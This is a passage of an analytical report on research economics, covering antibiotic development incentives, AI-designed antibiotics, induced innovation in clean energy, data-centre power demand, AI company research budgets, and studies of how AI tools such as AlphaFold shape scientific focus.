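Most large companies have given up antibiotic research, leaving it to small biotechnology firms that struggle to raise money. Only $1.8 billion of the $38 billion in venture capital for drug research between 2003 and 2013 went to drugs against microbes, according to *Antibiotic Discovery and Resistance*. The science has also become harder. About 40 percent of antibacterial programmes that companies started in the 1980s and 1990s led to an approved drug, compared with 23 percent of those from 2000 to 2009.

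### Bankrupt after approval

Achaogen, a Californian company, won FDA approval for the antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018. Plazomicin treats complicated urinary infections, including some that resist most other antibiotics. The US government had supported the drug's development with a contract worth more than $100 million. But Achaogen sold less than $1 million of plazomicin in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

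Achaogen had hoped to sell plazomicin for bloodstream infections too, but the FDA declined to approve that use. The company had enrolled only a few dozen patients in the trial because the infections were rare. Having so few patients keeps sales low and also makes it harder to prove that a drug works.

By the time Achaogen failed, it had paid for discovery and trials. Cheaper discovery would have left it with more cash, but sales would still not have covered the cost of making and marketing the drug.

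Large companies can absorb such losses but may choose not to. Merck has decided to stop selling Recarbrio in the United States, where the FDA approved it in 2019 for patients with few or no alternatives. In CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic for multidrug-resistant infections from US market*, infectious disease physician Amesh Adalja calls the resulting gap "immediate but narrow" and expects patients with hard-to-treat *Pseudomonas* infections to be most affected. Brad Spellberg, a hospital medical officer, told CIDRAP that Recarbrio did not differ meaningfully from several other drugs and "was never going to be used".

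Poor sales can therefore mean that a drug adds little. It is often hard to tell whether this is the case, because the trials that win approval for reserve antibiotics seldom show how the new drugs compare with existing ones in the sickest patients. *Reserve antibiotics* warns that companies could earn financial rewards for drugs of limited use if the conditions are lenient.

### From halicin to molecules designed by AI

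The best-known early success was halicin, in 2020. An MIT team tested about 2,300 molecules against the gut bacterium *E. coli* and trained a neural network to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would stop the bacteria growing. The team then used the network to search libraries of existing compounds and found halicin, which other researchers had studied as a diabetes drug. It worked against infections in mice. The team also searched 107 million other compounds and found eight more that killed or inhibited bacteria, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs*.

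Newer models design molecules that may never have existed. MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* describes a 2025 project that produced more than 36 million designs and two leading candidates, NG1 and DN1. The table compares them with halicin and with synthecin, which Swanson and colleagues reported in April 2026. MRSA is a drug-resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus* that often infects wounds.

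| Candidate | What the model did | New compounds made | Result in mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halicin (2020) | searched existing compounds | none needed for halicin | treated bacterial infections |
| NG1 (2025) | designed about 7 million molecules around one fragment | 2 | worked against drug-resistant gonorrhoea |
| DN1 (2025) | designed more than 29 million molecules freely | 22, of which 6 were active | cleared an MRSA skin infection |
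| Synthecin (2026) | searched 46 billion possible molecules | 79, of which 13 were potent | stopped an MRSA wound infection from growing |

In the 2025 project, chemical suppliers could make only two of the 80 designs the team chose against gonorrhoea. Swanson and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having their model combine purchasable building blocks through well-tested reactions. A second model scored each molecule on its predicted antibacterial activity and solubility, and the first model used the scores to improve its choices. Of the 79 molecules Swanson's team made, 13 were potent, while none of 44 molecules chosen at random showed any activity. Six of the 13 resembled known antibacterial compounds, so only seven counted as new.

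Synthecin's mouse test was small, with five treated and five untreated animals. After a day, treated wounds had less than a hundredth as many bacteria as untreated ones, but about as many as when treatment began.

AI can also help after a team has found a promising molecule. Researchers at McMaster University in Canada tested about 10,000 compounds in the laboratory and found enterololin, which targets a strain of *E. coli* linked to Crohn's disease. An AI tool then took 100 seconds to predict how enterololin works, a step that might otherwise have taken six months and $2 million, according to Contagion Live (2025). The researchers still had to confirm the prediction with mutant bacteria.

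None of these compounds has entered a human trial as an antibiotic. Nature's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance* (2026) describes AI-assisted antibiotics as still preclinical. In October 2026, the start-up Radical Numerics reported that a patient with a resistant *E. coli* infection had received a different kind of treatment, phages (viruses that kill bacteria) that the company had designed with AI. The FDA allowed this as compassionate use, outside a trial. *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection* (Bender, 2026) notes that the company is withholding the outcome to protect the patient's privacy, so the case does not show whether the treatment works or is safe.

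An older project that targets the same bacterial protein as NG1, LptA, is further ahead. The Swiss company Basilea began receiving public and charitable support for the project in 2020 and has now given its drug, BAL2420, to healthy volunteers in a first trial, according to BriefGlance's *Basilea Initiates First Human Trial for Novel Antibiotic BAL2420*. NG1 still needs chemical changes before further testing.

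Most of the money for the AI projects has come from funders who don't expect to profit from sales. American government agencies and philanthropists paid for NG1 and DN1, and a non-profit, Phare Bio, is developing them further. A family foundation has given more than $2 million to prepare enterololin for human trials (Dillon, 2026, *McMaster researcher awarded more than $2M from Weston Family Foundation*). Cheap AI tools let such funders explore far more molecules, but they still have to find someone to pay for trials and production.

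### How much cheaper discovery helps

Yin uses an estimate that trials account for two-thirds of the cost of developing drugs in general. If the same share applies to antibiotics, one that costs $1.5 billion to develop needs $1 billion for trials and $500 million for everything before them. The table shows how much the drug would have to earn each year to recover these costs in ten years.

| | Before trials | Trials | Total | Sales needed per year |
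|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $500 million | $1,000 million | $1,500 million | $150 million |
| Work before trials becomes 90% cheaper | $50 million | $1,000 million | $1,050 million | $105 million |
| Trials also become 50% cheaper | $50 million | $500 million | $550 million | $55 million |

Average sales of $46 million are too low in every row of the table. Under the earlier formula for research effort, the 90 percent saving before trials has the same effect as a 43 percent larger market, which would raise those sales to about $66 million. These figures make antibiotics look more profitable than they are, because they leave out the cost of making and selling the drug and treat money earned in the tenth year as if it arrived immediately. They also assume that AI makes everything before trials cheaper, including safety tests in animals.

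The likely saving is smaller. Finding a candidate ready for preclinical testing costs about €5 million to €10 million, excluding failed attempts, according to *Antibiotic Discovery and Resistance*. Santoro reports that the AI company Insilico Medicine went from choosing a target to a finished candidate in 18 months, instead of the usual four to six years, for about $2.6 million.

Companies usually judge a project by its net present value, which is its expected revenue minus its costs, with later money counted for less. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* puts the net present value of an antibiotic at minus $50 million, and says $200 million would make one attractive. If AI cut a $10 million discovery cost by 90 percent, the value would rise to only minus $41 million. If a company needed five such attempts to find one good candidate, AI would save $45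 million, and the project would still be $205 million short of the target. Other estimates of an antibiotic's value are as high as $100 million, which is half of what investors want.

AI could also help by finding molecules that are more likely to succeed. Santoro cites an analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered drugs of all kinds, in which 80 to 90 percent passed the first phase of trials, compared with about half of drugs historically. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug helps patients, their success rate was the usual 40 percent or so. If half of the drugs that reach the third phase succeed, one approval requires five drugs to enter the second phase, with or without AI. With AI, a company would need about six first-phase trials to get those five instead of ten, which would save only about $16 million at an average of $4 million per trial.

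Antibiotics may do better than other AI-discovered drugs in phase II trials. Santoro thinks drugs often fail there because scientists misunderstand the disease, whereas the cause of a bacterial infection is usually clear, and killing the bacteria usually cures it. This makes antibiotics well suited to AI discovery, so their weak finances are more likely due to a lack of revenue than to unsuitable science.

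### Paying for drugs that stay on the shelf

CARB-X, a partnership based at Boston University, provides push funding for early antibiotic research. In December 2026, it announced $1.4 million for Blacksmith Medicines, which is developing a treatment for resistant diarrhoeal infections (CARB-X, 2026). *New Antibiotic Weapon Gets Funding in War on Superbugs* (BriefGlance, 2026) reports another $6 million for Basilea's BAL2420 and says that CARB-X has supported 67 percent of the antibiotics now in phase 1 trials. The early pipeline clearly relies on CARB-X, although some of these projects might have been funded without it. But its grants do not guarantee buyers for a drug after approval, and Achaogen failed despite a much larger government contract.

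The US GAIN Act of 2012, which is still in force, gives qualifying antibiotics five extra years without generic competition. For most new drugs, this extends the period from five years to ten. For an antibiotic with average sales, the extra years would be worth at most about $110 million on the day of approval to investors who want a 10 percent return. They are often worth nothing, because a patent usually protects the drug for that long anyway. Plazomicin qualified for the extra years, but a lack of customers was a bigger problem for Achaogen than competition.

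An advance market commitment adds a top-up to the price of each dose, which would reward companies for selling more of an antibiotic that doctors should use sparingly. A subscription instead pays a company a fixed amount each year to keep the antibiotic available, however much of it doctors use.

In 2022 the National Health Service in England began paying subscriptions of up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, and in 2024 the UK launched a permanent scheme open to more drugs. The G7 countries have about 13 times the UK's national income. If they all paid in proportion to income, a drug would receive about $170 million a year, more than the $150 million it needs in the first row of the table. The first two drugs were already on sale, so the British trial shows that a health service can run subscriptions, but it doesn't show that they lead to new research. Any effect on discovery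 could take a decade to appear.

Many governments have tried pull incentives for antibiotics. *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives* lists 20 that are in operation or have been tried and eight that have been proposed. The European Union adopted a pharmaceutical reform on November 25, 2026 that includes a voluntary subscription model. Because the model is voluntary, much depends on national governments. In the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026), a German research network urges its government to put the model into practice.

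The proposed US PASTEUR Act would have the largest effect, since America is the biggest drug market. It would pay between $75 million and $300 million a year for each antibiotic or antifungal that scores well enough on innovation, benefit to patients and benefit to public health. The 2026 version added the scoring, partly because some lawmakers doubted that earlier versions would reliably pay for good drugs. Members of Congress first introduced the bill in 2020 and reintroduced it in the House in February 2026 and in the Senate in June. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

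Another 2026 proposal, the Stop Superbugs Act, would help researchers recruit patients for antibiotic trials more quickly, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development*. That would address the kind of recruitment problem that Achaogen had with its bloodstream trial and that better molecule design cannot solve.

The *PASTEUR Act 2026 One Pager* (2026), from Representative Buddy Carter's office, puts the programme's total budget at $6 billion. At today's costs, that would pay for four drugs at $150 million a year each for ten years. If AI cut the cost of the work before trials by 90 percent, each drug would need $105 million a year, and the same budget would pay for five drugs and most of a sixth.

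## Clean energy

Governments have spent decades creating a market for clean energy through fuel taxes, carbon prices and guaranteed payments for wind and solar power, while companies that develop antibiotics are still waiting for one. These energy policies have probably redirected more commercial innovation than any other deliberate effort in history. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expected the world to invest about $2.2 trillion in clean energy in 2025, twice as much as in fossil fuels.

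### Oil shocks and energy patents

The oil crisis of the 1970s had a similar effect before any government had a climate policy. American inventors filed 10 successful solar energy patent applications in 1972. Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in 1973, and the number rose to 36 that year, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975.

*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) measured this kind of response using American energy patents from 1970 to 1994. It found that a 10 percent rise in energy prices eventually raised the share of all patents that were in 11 energy technologies by about 3.5 percent. More than half of the increase came within five years, according to *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003). Because the estimate is for a share of patents, it describes the direction of invention and not just its total. It implies that a doubling of energy prices would raise the share by about 28 percent.

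One reason for the speed is that some of the ideas already existed. Popp's 1999 draft of the same study suggests that inventors took solar and other new energy supply technologies "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling. Improving established equipment, such as industrial furnaces, more often required new research.

Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes the drop to diminishing returns. Later inventors cited the newer energy patents less often, which suggests that those patents gave them less to build on. Politics doesn't explain the drop, because federal support for energy research was then at its highest. A sudden increase in spending on a neglected human need might likewise produce a burst of inventions and then a slowdown, even if the money continued.

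### Car makers and the price of fuel

National energy prices move with much else in the economy, so it is hard to be sure they caused the change in patents. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) addresses this by comparing car and engine companies that faced different fuel prices in the same year.

Oil costs roughly the same everywhere, but fuel taxes differ between countries and change at different times. Car makers also depend on different countries for their sales. Aghion and colleagues calculated an average fuel price for each company, weighting countries by where the company had taken out patents between 1965 and 1985, since companies seek protection where they expect to sell. If a company had filed 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American fuel prices made up two-thirds of its average and German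 ones a third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. The weights came from before the study period, 1986 to 2005, so later inventions could not affect them.

Aghion and colleagues studied patents from 3,412 companies and individual inventors. They counted only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, which excludes most trivial ones. They called patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles clean and patents on combustion engines dirty. A 10 percent rise in fuel prices led to about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones.

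Some "dirty" patents make combustion engines more efficient. Higher fuel prices had no clear effect on these patents, probably because higher prices make efficient engines more attractive than wasteful ones, but electric motors more attractive still. When Aghion and colleagues also count efficiency improvements, as Popp did, the response to a 10 percent price rise falls to between 4 and 6 percent, which is closer to Popp's result.

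Public concern about the climate might have raised both fuel taxes and clean patenting. But it would probably have raised electricity prices too, and higher electricity prices went with fewer clean patents, as we would expect if drivers compare the costs of charging and petrol. The result for clean patents is less certain than the headline figure suggests. With one older statistical method, the effect shrinks to about 2 percent and could be due to chance, though Aghion and colleagues argue that this method is unsuitable when past patents influence later ones.

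### Why companies keep inventing what they know

Past patents strongly influenced new ones, as path dependence predicts. An engineer who has spent 20 years on fuel injection can improve it more easily than she can design a battery, and her employer already has the test equipment. The table shows how a company's patenting changed when it, or other companies in the countries where its inventors worked, had accumulated 10 percent more patents.

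| 10 percent more | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Own past clean patents | +3.1% | no clear effect |
| Own past dirty patents | +1.4% | +5.6% |
| Other companies' clean patents | +2.7% | −0.9% |
| Other companies' dirty patents | −1.7% | +1.5% |

In the 1980s, inventors filed only a tenth as many clean patents as dirty ones each year. By 2005 they filed 60 percent as many, but the accumulated stock of dirty knowledge was still much larger. In simulations by Aghion and colleagues, clean knowledge would overtake dirty knowledge only well after 2030 if fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level. A permanent worldwide price increase of 40 percent would bring that forward to 2020, or to 2022 if the higher prices also cut economic growth by a quarter of a percentage point a year.

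Path dependence makes a change of direction slow to start but harder to reverse. When Aghion and colleagues held each company's accumulated knowledge at its 2005 level, the same 40 percent increase achieved much less, because new clean inventions no longer made further ones easier. If research moved from medicine to machines for 20 years, the same process would make it harder to move back. Drug companies would have fewer experienced chemists, and chip designers would have 20 more years of results to build on.

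### How long a subsidy has to last

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, worked out what path dependence means for policy. In their model, the economy combines a clean input and a dirty input, such as solar power and coal power. Scientists choose which of the two to improve and build on whatever quality it has already reached. The expected profit from clean research, relative to dirty research, is

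$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d}=\frac{\eta_c}{\eta_d}\left(\frac{p_c}{p_d}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\frac{L_c}{L_d}\,\frac{A_c}{A_d}.$$

Here η is a scientist's chance of success, $p$ is the price of the input, $L$ is the number of workers producing it, $A$ is the quality of its technology and α is the weight of machines in production. The price term represents the price effect, the ratio of workers represents the market-size effect, and the last term represents path dependence. Path dependence arises because a given percentage improvement is worth more in a technology that is already good.

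Prices and workers adjust to the state of technology. If scientists are equally likely to succeed in both fields and each improvement is small, the whole expression reduces to roughly

$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d}\approx\left(\frac{A_c}{A_d}\right)^{(1-\alpha)(\sigma-1)},$$

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, research goes to whichever technology is ahead, which then gets further ahead. Suppose α is 1/3 and σ is 4, so that the exponent is 2. If clean technology is half as good as dirty technology, clean research earns a quarter as much, and a subsidy has to roughly quadruple its profits to attract scientists.

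The subsidy can be temporary. If clean technology then improves by 5 percent a year while dirty technology doesn't improve, it catches up in about 14 years. After that, scientists stay in clean research without it. But if the government waits ten years while dirty technology improves by 5 percent a year, the gap grows from 2 times to 3.3 times. The subsidy then has to multiply profits by about 11 at first, and catching up takes 24 years.

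A carbon tax could also redirect research, but Acemoglu and colleagues find that it works better combined with a research subsidy. The tax discourages pollution today, while the subsidy rewards inventors for clean inventions that later researchers can build on without paying them. Popp estimates that in energy-intensive industries the median energy patent saved $14.5 million of energy in the long run, while companies spent an average of $2.25 million on research per patent. A tax high enough to achieve both without a subsidy would force people to cut their energy use more than the pollution alone justifies, while clean alternatives were still poor.

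Evidence from the car industry supports the tax more clearly than the subsidy. Aghion and colleagues found that government research subsidies had no detectable effect on clean patents, though they increased patents on more efficient combustion engines. Most of the money was for energy efficiency, so the study was a weak test of subsidies for electric cars.

### What happens when goods are poor substitutes

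A temporary subsidy is enough only if clean and dirty goods are close substitutes. In the example with α at 1/3, Acemoglu and colleagues' model has these outcomes:

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Research without a policy | Effect of a temporary clean subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | goes to the leading technology | redirects research permanently, and dirty production stops growing |
| between 1 and 1.5 | goes to the leading technology | redirects research permanently, but dirty production keeps growing |
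| below 1 | goes first to the lagging technology, then to both | no lasting effect |

In the middle case, clean inventions make the economy richer, which also increases production of the dirty good. Only a permanent policy then prevents an environmental disaster. When σ is below 1, the economy needs both goods, and in the model it avoids disaster only if growth stops.

Many human-facing and machine-facing goods belong in the bottom row. A better electric car takes buyers from petrol cars, which enlarges the market for the next improvement, but a better malaria drug takes no buyers from chips. A few years of subsidy for malaria research would therefore produce some useful drugs but would not make the research self-sustaining.

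In the bottom row, if medicine fell behind chips, rising prices would draw research back to it, as in the earlier example of food and chips. If research is equally productive in both fields, each ends up with half of the scientists, however far behind medicine started. But patients without money could not pay those prices, so they would need a lasting income or a permanent buyer to pay for them.

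### The European carbon market

The European Union has put a price on carbon since 2005 by requiring power stations and factories above a certain size to hold a tradable permit for each tonne they emit. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) uses the rules on which plants had to take part to estimate how the permit market affected patenting. The market increased low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 percent at the regulated companies but had no detectable effect on others. It raised low-carbon patenting across Europe by only about 1 percent.

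These figures imply that the regulated companies filed only about a tenth of Europe's low-carbon patents. The rules applied to businesses that burned fuel, but many inventions came from equipment makers. Those makers would gain only if their customers expected to need new equipment. The permits were also cheap for much of the early period, and their price fell almost to zero in 2007.

The regulated companies did not file fewer patents on other technologies, which suggests that they expanded their research instead of moving it. This is reassuring, but it may not hold for larger changes. A 1 percent increase is too small to cause a shortage of engineers, and the car makers' patents on dirty technologies did fall when fuel prices rose.

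The form of an environmental rule can also influence what companies invent. Before 1990, most new American coal plants had to install scrubbers that removed 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. The many improvements that companies patented made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, because companies earned nothing by exceeding 90 percent. The Clean Air Act of 1990 introduced tradable permits, which made every extra tonne removed worth money. Popp found fewer scrubber patents after that, but the new ones improved sulphur removal, and in 1995 power companies installed 11 scrubbers that removed at least 95 percent. A prize or purchase commitment for a drug that only has to meet a minimum standard could likewise give companies no reason to exceed it.

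### German subsidies and Chinese factories

Solar power is the best-known success of subsidizing demand. American scientists made a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for decades panels were too expensive for most uses on Earth. In 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels 20 years of payments at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour supplied, more than three times what households then paid for electricity. In 2010, Germany installed more than 7 gigawatts of panels, over two-fifths of the capacity installed worldwide that year.

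Electricity customers paid for the scheme, which also covered wind and other renewable power. By 2014 the surcharge was 6.24 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about €220 a year for a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Much of the solar panel manufacturing went to China, where companies with cheap loans and other state help built enormous factories to supply Germany and other European countries. Several German manufacturers went bankrupt. By 2022, China had more than 80 percent of the world's capacity at every main stage of panel production, according to the IEA.

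The average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell from about 46 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 4.4 cents in 2023, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Over several decades, the price of panels has fallen by roughly 20 percent each time the world's installed capacity doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by 89 percent. Early German customers therefore paid for experience that made panels cheaper for people in India and Kenya. A panel designed for Germany also works well in Kenya, unlike seed bred to resist American pests.

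The German subsidy was one of several causes of lower solar prices. Japan and the United States had supported solar earlier, the chip industry had developed ways to purify silicon, and Chinese state support lowered prices further. Falling prices also caused some of the growth in capacity, so the 20 percent figure overstates what buying more panels would achieve by itself. Most of the progress came from making a known product better and more cheaply, so the solar subsidy, like the pneumococcal vaccine commitment, is stronger evidence about production than about new science.

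Solar fits the prediction that support for a close substitute can be temporary. By 2024 Germany guaranteed small new rooftop systems only about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and developers in many countries build solar plants because they are the cheapest option. But the support lasted more than 20 years, and solar power at noon is a poor substitute for coal power on a winter evening. Acemoglu and colleagues expected clean energy to be a close substitute only if people could store and transport it efficiently, so solar now depends on progress in batteries and grids.

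### Data centres as customers for power

Machines are now an important source of electricity demand. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures cited in *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026). Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) gives about 485 terawatt-hours for 2025. In November 2026 the agency projected 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

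Some of this demand pays for technology that people could also use. In June 2025, Google agreed to buy 200 megawatts from the first commercial plant that Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to build, although no fusion plant has ever supplied a grid. In January 2026, Meta announced agreements for up to 6.6 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2035. Part of that will come from existing power stations, but part depends on new reactor designs from TerraPower and Oklo. These contracts are pull incentives, like a government's promise to buy a vaccine. If the reactors work and become cheaper, households and hospitals can use their electricity too.

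Much of the money data centres spend on electricity goes to older technology. Gui and Dai cite an IEA projection that renewables will meet about half of the growth in data centres' electricity use, with gas and coal supplying much of the rest. Utilities that suddenly need more power have run existing fossil plants harder, postponed closures and ordered new gas plants.

In Gui and Dai's model, whether extra clean power replaces fossil power depends on how quickly an AI system's value grows relative to its energy use. Suppose doubling a system's capability takes three times as much energy. If it also makes the system four times as valuable, the developer wants the most capable system possible and will use fossil power to get it. Building more solar plants then allows more AI without eliminating fossil power. If doubling capability only doubles the system's value, energy costs limit how capable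 a system the developer wants, and enough clean power can eventually supply everything. Competition between developers can help when the market is only moderately profitable, because thinner margins make them more careful about energy.

The model treats clean power as a supply set aside for AI, so it doesn't cover the effect on other customers' bills. The clearest evidence of that effect comes from PJM, which runs the electricity grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand is highest. The price for the year starting in June 2025 was $270 per megawatt-day, up from $29 the year before. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that year's $14.7 billion total cost to existing and expected data centres. The $9.3 billion is about $140 for each person in the region, though businesses pay part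 of it. Both auctions PJM held in 2025, for later years, ended at the maximum price allowed.

High prices should eventually attract new power plants, but a plant can take many years to plan, build and connect to the grid. Until then, households compete with data centres for the existing supply and pay more for electricity whether or not they use AI. Regulators can reduce this cost by making data centres pay for the plants and power lines built for them. They also need firm commitments from the data centres' owners, because if a planned data centre never opens, other customers may have to pay for what the utility built to serve it.

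## What AI-run research works on now

AI companies use their data centres for research as well as for serving customers, and most of that research is on AI itself. Spending figures for the last few years show roughly how the world divides its research between machines and people. They give less information about what AI systems are working on, which companies mostly keep private.

### Research budgets

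Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. Each of the seven large drug companies in the same comparison, including Merck, Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson and Pfizer, spent less on its ongoing research.

The drug industry as a whole still spends far more on research than any AI company. In The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan puts the large drug companies' research spending at $150 billion to $200 billion a year. Six technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia) together already spend a similar amount, about $184 billion according to their annual reports for 2024.

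| | Period | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Large drug companies, research | one year | 150 to 200 |
| Six technology companies, research | 2024 | 184 |
| US National Institutes of Health, budget | one year | about 48 |
| OpenAI, all costs | 2025 | 34 |
| Anthropic, research | first half of 2026 | 9.7 |
| Neglected diseases, research by all surveyed funders | 2023 | 4.2 |

Not all of the technology total is for machines, since people use phones and video services directly. In the European Commission's yearly scoreboard of the largest corporate research spenders, health companies have accounted for about a fifth of the total in recent years, and makers of computer hardware and software for about two-fifths. But the scoreboard sorts companies by industry rather than by who uses the results, so its technology share also mixes research for people with research for machines. The US government's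 survey of business research also sorts spending mainly by industry.

The figure for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, comes from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on a leaked financial statement. OpenAI's revenue that year was only $13 billion, and nearly half its costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

Computing power would be a better measure of AI-run research than money, but AI companies don't generally publish how they divide their computing power between subjects. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and about $2 billion on computing for its customers. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and Sacra puts them at $18.8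 billion for the first nine months. Both totals combine Anthropic's own research with the work Claude does for customers, such as a biologist's cancer project or a bank's software.

Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. After reading the company's stock market filing, he concludes that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). AI improving AI would be an extreme case of path dependence, because each improvement would make the AI better at finding the next one.

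These budgets make research's shift away from people look larger than it is. A better AI model counts as machine-facing, but drug companies can use it the day it comes out. How much they gain depends on what AI is good at in science.

### AI papers cover less ground

The largest study of AI in science is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, which *Nature* published in January 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics because the question was what happens when scientists in other fields adopt AI.

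To find the papers that used AI, Hao and colleagues trained a language model on articles from AI journals and conferences, then used it to classify every paper by its title and abstract. When they compared a sample of its results with the judgement of human experts, the model scored 0.875, where 1 would mean that it missed no AI papers and mislabelled no others as AI. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

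Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't. Scientists who used AI worked in smaller teams, mostly because those teams included fewer junior scientists.

As a group, though, AI papers covered fewer topics. Hao and colleagues used software that gives each paper a position in a space with 768 dimensions, so that papers on similar subjects are close together. They then took equal batches of AI and non-AI papers and measured how far each batch spread:

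$$\text{knowledge extent}=\max_i \lVert p_i-c\rVert .$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of paper $i$ and $c$ is the average position of the batch, so the measure is the distance from the centre to the most unusual paper. The typical distance was 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers. This measure is fragile because it depends on one unusual paper, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure that uses the whole distribution. The narrowing appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 smaller fields.

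Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds" of researchers who work on the same popular problem without building on each other's work. Some of these researchers probably repeat what others have already done.

Hao and colleagues found that the topics where scientists had adopted AI differed from others in how much data was available. Funding priority and a topic's previous influence had almost nothing to do with adoption. This is the most important finding for the forecast because, if it is right, money is not the main influence on where scientists have applied AI so far.

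Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish that AI caused the narrowing. Fields with plenty of data may have been more concentrated before anyone used AI in them. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may also adopt new tools sooner and would have published more anyway. AI users' advantage remained when the study compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

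The 4.63 percent is a difference between AI papers and other papers. Since AI papers are less than 1 percent of the total, science as a whole is very unlikely to have narrowed by that much. Most of the AI in the study is old. The most common methods include statistical techniques that scientists were using decades before chatbots, and the results for recent language models are preliminary. The study also counts a chemist who asks Claude to plan an experiment as a non-user if the abstract doesn't mention it.

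### Did AlphaFold help neglected proteins?

AlphaFold2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is a cleaner test because it arrived suddenly and does one thing. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Determining a shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predictions at once, free for scientists to use.

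Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied research on about 570,000 proteins. Experimenters had already solved the shapes of about 8 percent of them, so AlphaFold added little for those and a great deal for the rest. After AlphaFold's release, basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on the solved ones, and by 2024 the relative increase was 35 to 40 percent. Papers on the unsolved proteins were also more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that its predictions caused the increase.

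The shift started from a very low base. Before AlphaFold, a solved protein had at least nine times as many papers as an unsolved one. If attention to solved proteins stayed constant, a 40 percent increase for unsolved ones would only narrow the gap to about 6.4 times.

Hill and Stein found no similar increase in early drug research on unsolved proteins, which they measured by counting laboratory tests of whether possible drugs attach to each protein. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies don't publish many of their own tests. The most likely explanation is that companies need more than a protein's shape before they spend money on it. They also want evidence that the protein matters in a disease, which takes years of experiments with cells and animals to collect. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could target as many as 4,500 human proteins, and that approved drugs target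 only about 15 percent of them.

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold could predict with high confidence. For a protein that it covered fully, the number of new experimental structures rose by 41 percent, and new structures of already solved proteins rose by 64 percent. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase. These newly solved proteins tended to be close relatives of ones already solved, and fewer had a new kind of shape.

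These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hill and Stein's result is about biologists who use protein shapes to study something else, such as what a protein does in a disease. For them, a prediction makes it easier to study a protein they knew little about. Mohnen and Gans studied the specialists who determine the shapes. A good prediction makes determining a protein's structure for the first time less valuable to these specialists, because they already have a fair idea of what they will find. It also helps them study how a familiar protein moves or how a drug attaches to it. So AlphaFold could lead biologists in general to study a wider range of proteins, while structural biologists concentrate on familiar ones.

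The narrowing could still matter later. AlphaFold learned from experimental structures, and its successors will learn from the ones scientists are producing now. If scientists skip the strangest proteins because a prediction looks good enough, later AI models will have less data on those proteins. No laboratory is rewarded for preventing this, so Mohnen and Gans treat it as a harm that scientists impose on future users.

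### Easy data and cheap answers

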